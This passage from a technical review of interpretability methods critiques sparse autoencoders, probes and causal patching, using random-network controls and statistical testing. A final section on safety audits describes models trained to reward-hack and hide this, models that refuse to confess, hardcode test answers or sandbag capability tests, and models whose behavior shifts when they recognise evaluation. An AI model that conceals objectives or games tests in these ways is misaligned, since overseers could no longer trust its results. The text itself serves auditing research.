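$$2.78\cdot\sqrt{2}\cdot s\approx3.93\,s$$

For probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so gaps below 0.035 may be noise, including the headline gap of 0.03 between the trained and frozen autoencoders. For auto-interpretability, the smallest reliable gap was 0.016, slightly less than the 0.02 difference between 0.90 and 0.88. These thresholds come from a different autoencoder, so they are only a rough guide to the frozen comparisons.

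Chanin then scored autoencoders repeatedly during training, including on the two measures Chanin judged too unreliable to use. Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that class more than probes for other classes. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a biased probe, switches off the latents behind the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

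Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the designs with confidence: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of a newer probing test and RAVEL's combined editing score. On several others, including probing with one latent, a different design scored best for each seed. The newer probing test uses 113 data sets, compared with five in the standard version that Korznikov's group used. Repeating the frozen comparison with the newer test would show whether the probing results were close because random directions work nearly as well as trained ones or because the standard test is too insensitive to separate them.

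A measure can also be precise and still reflect the wrong thing, so Chanin compared scores with the true quality of autoencoders trained on artificial data. Spurious Correlation Removal was negatively related to true quality when the test switched off many latents. Some of the autoencoders had random or shuffled parts, and one was perfect by construction, which Korznikov's comparison on language models could not include. The perfect autoencoder helps explain a small gap between a trained and a random one. Training has achieved little if the perfect one scores much higher than both, whereas the test is at fault if all three score about the same.

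### Latents that change with the random seed

Random starting weights also affect autoencoders that train without restrictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 latents and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders, which had recovered the most features in the artificial data, depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty, even at equal sparsity.

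Lazy training would lead to such disagreement even if two autoencoders learned exactly the same thing. Suppose both learn the same component u for a latent but keep a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated random starts $r_1$ and $r_2$. With all three directions perpendicular, the cosine between the finished latents is

$$(0.8\,r_1+0.6\,u)\cdot(0.8\,r_2+0.6\,u)=0.36$$

A procedure that requires a cosine of 0.7 would count them as different. Latents that do reach that threshold across seeds have probably moved well away from their random starts. These latents are therefore evidence against a purely lazy account of training, but only for their part of the dictionary.

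Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the latents that do not reappear from seed to seed in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable latents matter little individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they lie in low-dimensional regions of activation space that do reappear across seeds.

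Two autoencoders can cover the same plane without sharing any directions. One might use (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If a reviewer finds a latent described as "deception" with one seed but not with another, the model may still represent something in that region, even though the latent's exact direction is arbitrary. For the same reason, the absence of such a latent from a single autoencoder is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

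The usual scores do not show whether latents are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on only 1, 5 or 10 percent of the activations from a 500-million-token run. Reconstruction and probing scores often stayed close to those of the full run, and auto-interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. The group then paired each latent with one from the full run, and counted the pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

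| Design | Tokens | Same match for encoder and decoder | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

These figures may overstate how much the data determine. In two of the three example pairs the group prints, the latent has the same number in both autoencoders (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). With thousands of latents, that would be extremely unlikely unless both runs began with the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement would come from those shared weights. The two versions of latent 2,782 have an average cosine of less than 0.2, so a match by itself can mean very little.

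A latent can also be unreliable within a single autoencoder. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 stay active when someone paraphrases a passage. Among rare latents (those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs), the share that stayed active fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent when the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved at the same time, and the size of the dictionary made almost no difference.

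A latent can drop out when a text is paraphrased because TopK keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two latents and the three highest scores are 3.00, 1.02 and 1.00. If a paraphrase changes the last two scores to 1.00 and 1.01, the latent in second place drops out although its score has barely changed. In the experiments, active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94 percent of the time, and those farthest from it dropped out less than 1 percent of the time. Training the autoencoder to preserve the order of latents with such close scores raised the survival rate of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

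Some of these losses are legitimate, because a latent that responds to a particular word should switch off when that word disappears. They are a serious problem for a latent that is supposed to represent an idea. A reviewer who relied on a rare latent to flag deceptive passages could miss many of them because of the model's wording.

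## Causal methods on random networks and explanations as statistical estimates, 2023 to 2026

Probes and sparse autoencoders can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. Many researchers therefore prefer causal methods, which change an activation and record what happens to the output. If the output changes as predicted, the activation seems to do what the researcher thinks it does, but these tests can also mislead. In 2023, researchers changed a language model's answers by intervening on a layer that normally contributes almost nothing to them. In 2025, another group fitted an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights.

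### Swapping activations between two inputs

Suppose a network receives four symbols and answers yes if the two symbols match in both the left and right pairs, or in neither. It answers yes to AABB and to CDEF. A researcher suspects that the network checks the left pair, then the right pair, and then compares the two results.

To test this with activation patching, the researcher runs the network on CDEF and saves the activations that supposedly hold the result for the left pair, then runs the network on AABB with those activations replaced by the saved ones. Under the suspected algorithm, the left pair now counts as different while the right pair still matches, so the answer should be no. The network outputs yes for both original inputs, so a no is good evidence that the saved activations hold the result for only one pair.

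In an interchange intervention, researchers make the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, then compare the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the answers agree. If it is high, they conclude that the algorithm describes, at a simpler level, what the network does. This relation is called causal abstraction.

A network may store the result along a direction in activation space instead of in particular neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, adjusts candidate directions until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. Like a probe, the search is trained on many examples with known answers, so it is also unclear how much of its success comes from that training.

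### A pathway the network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained one way a successful patch can mislead. Let a be the activations for the input that supplies the new value, b those for the input that receives it, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

$$b'=b+(v\cdot a-v\cdot b)\,v$$

Their example is a network that turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and then outputs the third plus twice the second, so the output is always x. The first unit contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The table shows the result of patching the value from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1.

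| Direction patched | Activations afterward | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the one on the third unit, although neither of the two units it changes normally affects the output. The first unit's value differs between the inputs, and the patch moves part of that difference into the dormant second unit, which changes the output.

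Makelov's group then found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how the model does this. Some components signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components use that signal to pick the other name. An MLP layer between them, which processes each token separately, had seemed to contribute little. Makelov's group ran distributed alignment search on this layer and measured how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds for the right name. A 100 percent reduction leaves the model with no preference between the names.

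| What the group patched | Drop in log-odds | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The typical log-odds were 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favor of the right name. A 46.7 percent drop in the log-odds reduces the odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is a large effect even though the answer rarely changes. Yet replacing the whole layer, including this direction, had no such effect.

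The third row shows why. The layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions cannot affect anything later in the model. Removing the part of the patched direction that lies among them cut the effect by about 70 percent, when it should have made no difference if the direction carried the signal. A similar step left the residual-stream direction's effect nearly intact, at 127.5 percent.

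Another possible explanation for the first two rows is that the layer carries two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely because, by their argument, almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

Wu, Geiger and five co-authors published a reply to these arguments in 2024. The seven include all five inventors of distributed alignment search. Geiger is also listed as a co-author of the conference version of the paper they were answering.

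Whether "illusion" is the right word depends partly on the choice of axes. In the three-unit network, the activation along the supposedly illusory direction is $x/\sqrt2$, and the output weights multiply it by $\sqrt2$ to produce the network's whole output, $x$. If we rotate the axes, this direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and of the other two, one is disconnected and the other is dormant. This point appears in a footnote to the 2023 paper. The distinction is less arbitrary in GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

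The same mechanism may explain a finding by Hase and colleagues that a small change to a layer's weights can replace a fact in a language model even if the model does not seem to store the fact in that layer. Makelov's group showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, which can therefore work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit is thus weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. The group did not reject patching, and it considered the residual-stream direction genuine because the earlier analysis of the model gave independent reasons to expect the signal there.

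### Algorithms fitted to random networks

Distributed alignment search normally looks for directions, which amounts to rotating the activations before the swap and rotating them back afterward. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, the function that translates the activations, can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

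- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's intermediate results in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the map as a lookup table. No two inputs share the same activations, so a flexible enough map can identify each input from its activations and assign it the intermediate results the algorithm computes. A swap can create a combination of results that no single input produces. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give the right answer for that combination, and the map translates the combination into them. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to turn the activations it receives into an output.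 The group described this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

To see how much of this happens in practice, the group used small reversible neural networks as maps. The first task was the one with two pairs, with lists of four numbers as symbols. On a network with three layers of 16 units and random weights, the most complex map was over 80 percent accurate, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. On the trained network, rotations were much less accurate in the third layer than in the first, which suggests that the separate results for the two pairs become hard to find in later layers. But the flexible maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, so a researcher's conclusion about where the network keeps its intermediate results would depend on the map.

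Flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. For one that stores the first symbol, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. A map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted them with over 99 percent accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it could not exceed 55 percent, probably because it was too small to act as a lookup table for so many.

In the second task, Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to name the recipient in sentences like those about Mary and John. The algorithm's only intermediate result was whether the repeated name had come first or second. With random weights, models of every size reached 100 percent. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but only the two largest models ever learn it, so the experiment also covers cases outside the theorem.

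The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy at almost every stage, including before training. Rotations followed the model's own accuracy more closely and came close to 100 percent only once training was complete, so restricting the maps to rotations restored much of the difference between trained and untrained networks. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may also have learned part of it, and the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear too.

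Restricting the search to rotations also assumes that the network stores its intermediate results along linear directions. Researchers have found some results that networks store differently, and the restricted search could miss them. Sutter and colleagues knew of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Probe researchers had faced the same problem when Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks.

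A further experiment separated random from trained networks without restricting the maps. The main experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. When the group tested the maps on names absent from training, even the complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the complex maps remained perfect and rotations did reasonably well. The complex maps probably failed on the random model because it has no common procedure for producing a name, so a map has to learn how to steer it toward each name separately. The result covers one algorithm in one model, but it shows that testing on new names can reveal when a map has memorized its answers.

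### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found signals in its brain that appeared to track the photographs. The analysis tested each small volume of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test, about ten will pass.

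*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. It collects cases in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods produced such explanations for random networks, including results from Adebayo's, Heap's and Sutter's groups. It also covers circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behavior. Méloux and colleagues had searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random.

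The paper adds a small demonstration with 300 sentences from film reviews and a randomly initialized BERT. At the usual 5 percent significance level, many components of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive. These correlations are the direct equivalent of the salmon, and correcting for the number of tests should remove most of them. A probe on the same activations also did better than guessing. That result is harder to dismiss because a random network passes on real information about the words, and some words are more common in positive reviews. Correcting for multiple tests would not help here, so the probe's score needs to be compared with scores from other random networks.

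*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as an estimate, like an average from a survey, that comes with uncertainty and with a stated alternative. The researcher first specifies which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(\text{network's answer to }q,\;\text{answer to }q\text{ from }e\big)\big]$$

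Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case, equal to 1 − L(e) when the questions are swaps and each wrong answer counts as 1. The accuracy comes from a finite sample of swaps, and often from a search that can give a different result when repeated, but researchers usually report it as a single number.

### Testing a score against 19 random networks

To test a score, a researcher applies the complete method to the trained network and to B random ones. "Complete" matters here, because any probe or alignment map must be trained afresh for each network. The p-value is

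$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

Suppose a probe is 80 percent accurate on the trained network and 61 to 74 percent accurate on 19 random ones. If the trained network were just another random network, each of the 20 would be equally likely to score highest, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If two of the random networks had scored 80 percent or more, p would be 3/20 = 0.15.

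The number of random networks limits how strong the result can be. With one random network, as in the shuffled-transformer control that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, p cannot be lower than 0.5. A single comparison can still be convincing if the gap is very large and there is reason to think that random networks differ little from one another.

The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the gap. It would be 0.05 whether the trained network scored 75 or 99 percent, so researchers should report the difference too. Testing many layers brings back the salmon study's problem with false alarms. With 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. The simplest correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12 for a single layer, which takes at least 239 random networks.

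### How the null model changes the meaning

A low p-value is evidence against the particular null model tested, so its meaning depends on what that model lacks. Two experiments in the paper, each using 100 random networks, illustrate this. In the first, probes that classified reviews as positive or negative did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on randomly initialized versions of BERT. In the second, probes for parts of speech did better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but much of it is available from the words alone.

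The third experiment used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layers they were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

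That p-value is relevant to the claim that the later layers add geographical information. It does not test whether the model learned any geography at all, because the null model keeps the trained embeddings. Testing that would require randomizing the embeddings as well.

A badly chosen null model can make the test useless. One option in the paper is to rotate the trained network's activations at random. A standard linear probe can undo any rotation, so it scores the same on all 19 rotated versions as on the original, and p = 20/20 = 1 regardless of what the network learned. But a random rotation is a good control for the claim that individual neurons have special meanings, because it keeps the information and mixes up the neurons.

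The choice of score matters as much. With familiar names, Sutter's complex maps scored 100 percent on both the random and trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, and a tie counts against the trained version. With new names, the trained version would score higher than the random one.

Comparing a trained network with fully randomized ones does not show why the trained network scores higher. A probe for deception might score higher on the trained network than on all 19 random networks because it detects a text's topic. Ruling this out requires a null model that represents topics but not deception, and randomizing the weights does not produce one. Shuffling labels can provide a more specific control, as in the 2026 study of written reasoning that shuffled them only among states at the same position.

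The paper claims that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain when the test fully randomizes the weights. This claim is too strong because a test at the 5 percent level still passes a random network up to one time in twenty.

### Explanations that fit equally well

A method can beat every random network and still not show which of several explanations is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could, in principle, determine its value. The paper considers lack of identifiability the more serious problem and illustrates it with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a possible circuit, a researcher sets the units outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still right.

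| Circuit | Right output in normal use? | Prediction for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Prediction for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | No | 0 | 0 |
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits pass in normal use, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. Preferring the smallest leaves a tie between A and B, which are interchangeable. Setting the units one at a time identifies the circuit with both, because only that circuit predicts both results. A reviewer who stopped after the first test might report A as the source of an unwanted behavior and switch it off, but B would still produce it.

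In this network, the interventions to try are obvious. In a large one, backup pathways may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which changes will reveal them. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one arbitrarily. Asking more questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit, while allowing more complex explanations can increase it, as it did with Sutter's flexible maps.

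The paper argues that even if a network carries out a particular computation, and so has a right explanation, finding it still requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. Some would instead judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. That is reasonable, but random networks can also score well on a benchmark of usefulness, so it needs a control too. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

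Computing time is a more practical objection. According to the paper, the tests need not take much of it, because they don't require retraining the network under study and some null models need a single run or less. This holds for simple probes but not for sparse autoencoders, which researchers must retrain for each random network. At the rate Heap and colleagues reported for their largest model, 19 random versions would take about 1,330 hours on one processor. Korznikov and colleagues' protocol requires fewer runs, but with three random seeds, the smallest p-value the paper's test could give is 0.25.

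## Controls on interpretability evidence in safety assessments, 2025 and 2026

Before releasing a language model, a company may use interpretability methods to look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to deceive. If the search finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the methods may have missed the fault. Researchers can tell these cases apart only when they already know whether the model has a fault, so since 2025 they have trained faults into models and had other people, or AI agents, look for them. Interpretability tools helped in some of these tests, but simpler tools often helped more.

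### Finding planted behaviors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the scores that guided its training (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams with access to the model's activations and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompting and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

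This seems to show the value of access to a model's internals, but the fourth team also lacked the training data. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, was a good baseline in this game. The game had no control team with the training data but without the activations. Four teams is also a very small sample. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team with the least access.

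In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human players with an AI agent, because people cannot play the game again once they have learned the answer. The group built 56 models for the agent to investigate, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant each behavior, the group trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 documents that described it. The group then trained every model not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or with KTO, a stronger method that also penalized confessions.

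The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the behavior, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The group repeated this 16 times for every model and tool. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
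| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools have the model continue a raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or finish an answer whose opening words the investigator has chosen. None of them uses activations. A second language model supplies many different prompts for these tools, and without that help they did no better than ordinary chat.

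Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then trained by imitation not to confess. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained with KTO, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

But a low average can hide real successes. One behavior was skepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's latents pointed to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then confirmed the suspicion by asking the model about AI policy. Two simpler tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and without that comparison the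 result would look like a strong case for sparse autoencoders.

A tool can also produce the right evidence without leading to the right conclusion. One model passed impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers in its code. The autoencoder's latents for this model included one for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The honesty direction did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In a real assessment, where the answer is unknown, an assessor could mistake such a confession for a discovery. The benchmark's success rate reflects this problem only indirectly, since all 56 models have a planted behavior and wrong guesses are not penalized. Measuring false alarms would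 require running the same agent on models without a planted behavior, as Adebayo's group did with clean networks in its 2022 study of saliency maps.

Behaviors from narrow training may also be easier to detect than faults that arise over long and varied training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. But they also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on capability tests. The advantage of simple tools may therefore not extend to every kind of fault.

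### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A company can also use interpretability to monitor a deployed model. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller language models. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to generalize well, because if latents match the model's concepts, the classifier should pick up the idea of harm and ignore accidental patterns in its training data.

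The group trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks absent from training. Some of the test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. Classifiers based on a single latent could not fit the training data. Classifiers based on about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the group had expected. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

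To test whether the autoencoder loses relevant information, the group also trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the activations. Their AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the raw activations by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. The usual test, which uses familiar prompts, therefore barely detects a loss that is about 27 times as large on new prompts. This matters for a safety monitor because users will keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests.

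The group noted that the comparison was not entirely fair to the autoencoders. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless collection contained questions. The group removed such differences before training the probes, so the autoencoder may have contributed to the linear probe's success, although simpler methods might have found the same problem.

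Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers on many data sets. Because a method that performs worse on average can still be useful if it performs better in some cases, they compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with one that also included autoencoders. They could not build an extended toolkit that was consistently better. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they called these results "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier.

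A comparison of toolkits is fair only if the choice of method for each data set does not depend on the test scores. Choosing after seeing the scores would make any added method look useful. For example, if two equally good methods have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the higher of their two scores is on average 0.011 too high.

Smith's group described another way an average auto-interpretability score can mislead. Suppose 97,000 of an autoencoder's 100,000 latents each respond to one pair of neighboring tokens, and the other 3,000 are unreadable but always active and do all the reconstruction. If the readable latents score 1 and the others 0.5, the average is 0.985, although almost every latent active at any given moment is unreadable. The group recommended also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active, which in this example is close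 to 0.5.

Marks disputed what the probing experiments show. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts need not generalize better than one without that restriction. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the experiment starts from a human definition of harm, while the model may use a slightly different concept. A latent that captured the model's own concept perfectly could then perform worse than a probe trained on the human labels.

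These objections are a stronger defense of the claim that latents correspond to something in the model than of using autoencoders for monitoring, because a company that wants to block harmful requests needs a classifier for its own definition of harm. A member of the DeepMind team made a similar point in reply to Marks and added that the size of the gap counted against the autoencoders.

### Descriptions of activations in words

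Some newer methods feed a model's activations to a second language model, called a verbalizer, which answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. These answers are easier to understand than a list of latents, but the verbalizer can produce a plausible answer without using the activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts one token's activations into the verbalizer without training it further, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions from the activations of a whole text. They first used a standard task with questions such as what currency is used in a country the text mentions. As a control, they gave the same questions and the original text to a language model that did not receive the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B,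 the control and LIT were each right 64 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes.

A verbalizer does not receive the text, so the group tested whether the text could be recovered from the activations. They trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. Accuracy was again 64 percent, averaged over six kinds of question. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to recover the country's name and supply the currency from its own knowledge, so a correct answer is not evidence that the studied model knows the currency.

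To separate the two models' knowledge, the group invented people with a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and taught these facts only to the studied model. In one version, the attributes fitted the person's name, so that somebody with an Italian name might like Italian food. In another, the group shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the people and the attributes were fantasy. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes:

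| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizers did best when they could guess from the name. When the studied model had learned shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes' score of 0.12 is probably largely luck, because the method gives one answer for each of the verbalizer's layers and the group counted it as right if any answer was.

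Li's group also trained the verbalizer, instead of the studied model, on the fantasy facts. The average accuracy was 0.27 for LIT and 0.37 for Patchscopes, at least as high as when both models had learned the facts. The group wrote that a faithful verbalizer would score zero. That is slightly too strict, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and a verbalizer that had learned those values would sometimes guess right. But the result shows that a verbalizer can report facts the studied model does not have.

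The failures on fantasy facts may also have occurred because no method could extract the facts from the activations the studied model produced while reading a question, even though it had learned them. A linear probe reached an average accuracy of only 0.25 in a related test with at most ten possible answers. The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, so they do not settle how well larger verbalizers work.

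AuditBench provides a better control for one newer method, activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. AuditBench gave the oracles activations from 50 general prompts not specially connected to the planted behavior, so the text alone could hardly reveal it. With the oracle's descriptions, the agent identified the skepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, which is reasonable evidence that the descriptions contained information from the activations. On the models trained with KTO, however, tools that used activations did not help on average.

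Anthropic used a verbalizer on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the model's safety report, the verbalizer was an earlier version of the same model, trained to summarize the activations at single tokens. Anthropic warned that the verbalizer might invent things but treated a concept mentioned at many positions as solid evidence. Repetition guards against random errors, but not against a verbalizer that recovers the topic of the text and adds what it knows, because the topic is the same at every position. Two versions of one model share most of their knowledge, so the verbalizer's guesses would usually agree with what the studied model knows. A version of the text-only control would detect such guesses by giving the same earlier model the text and the verbalizer's questions without the activations.

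### Steering and awareness in Anthropic's system cards

A system card describes a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6 using methods that included activation oracles, sparse autoencoder latents and attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another and the output. Interpretability evidence in system cards often concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes tests, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

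Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 against its internal representation of being tested. According to the conclusion quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three steering directions. The effect on deception and on omitting important information was modest but slightly larger than in earlier models.

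Such a result needs a comparison with random directions of the same length, because steering may damage a model's judgment in general. The conclusion for Opus 4.6 describes the kind and rough size of the change but does not compare it with random directions. The effect of steering with strength α along a direction v of length 1 shows what the comparison can establish. If M is the rate of misbehavior, h the activations and g the gradient of M, then for small α

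$$M(h+\alpha v)\approx M(h)+\alpha\,(g\cdot v)$$

In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with g, so a direction with a cosine of only 0.1 has ten times the effect of a typical random one. Outperforming random directions is therefore a fairly easy test, which a direction for cooking or grammar might also pass. Comparing against directions for unrelated concepts would be a harder test. With strong steering, the formula no longer holds and any direction may disrupt the model. Random directions are most useful for detecting this disruption.

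For Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who felt them. Steering with positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering with negative emotions made them less common. These opposite effects do not show that emotion is the cause. General damage would probably push the rate the same way both times, but when steering is weak, −v has the opposite effect of v for any direction, including a random one. Stronger evidence would be that several emotion directions all had larger effects than random ones, and that the sign of the effect always followed the emotion.

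Anthropic offered two interpretations of its result on evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. The model may misbehave more in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, which would also protect it in real use. Comparisons with other directions cannot settle which is right, but thezvi thought it should not be difficult to test. One way would be to apply the same steering while the model handles real requests for misuse, and check whether its representation of being tested is active there too.

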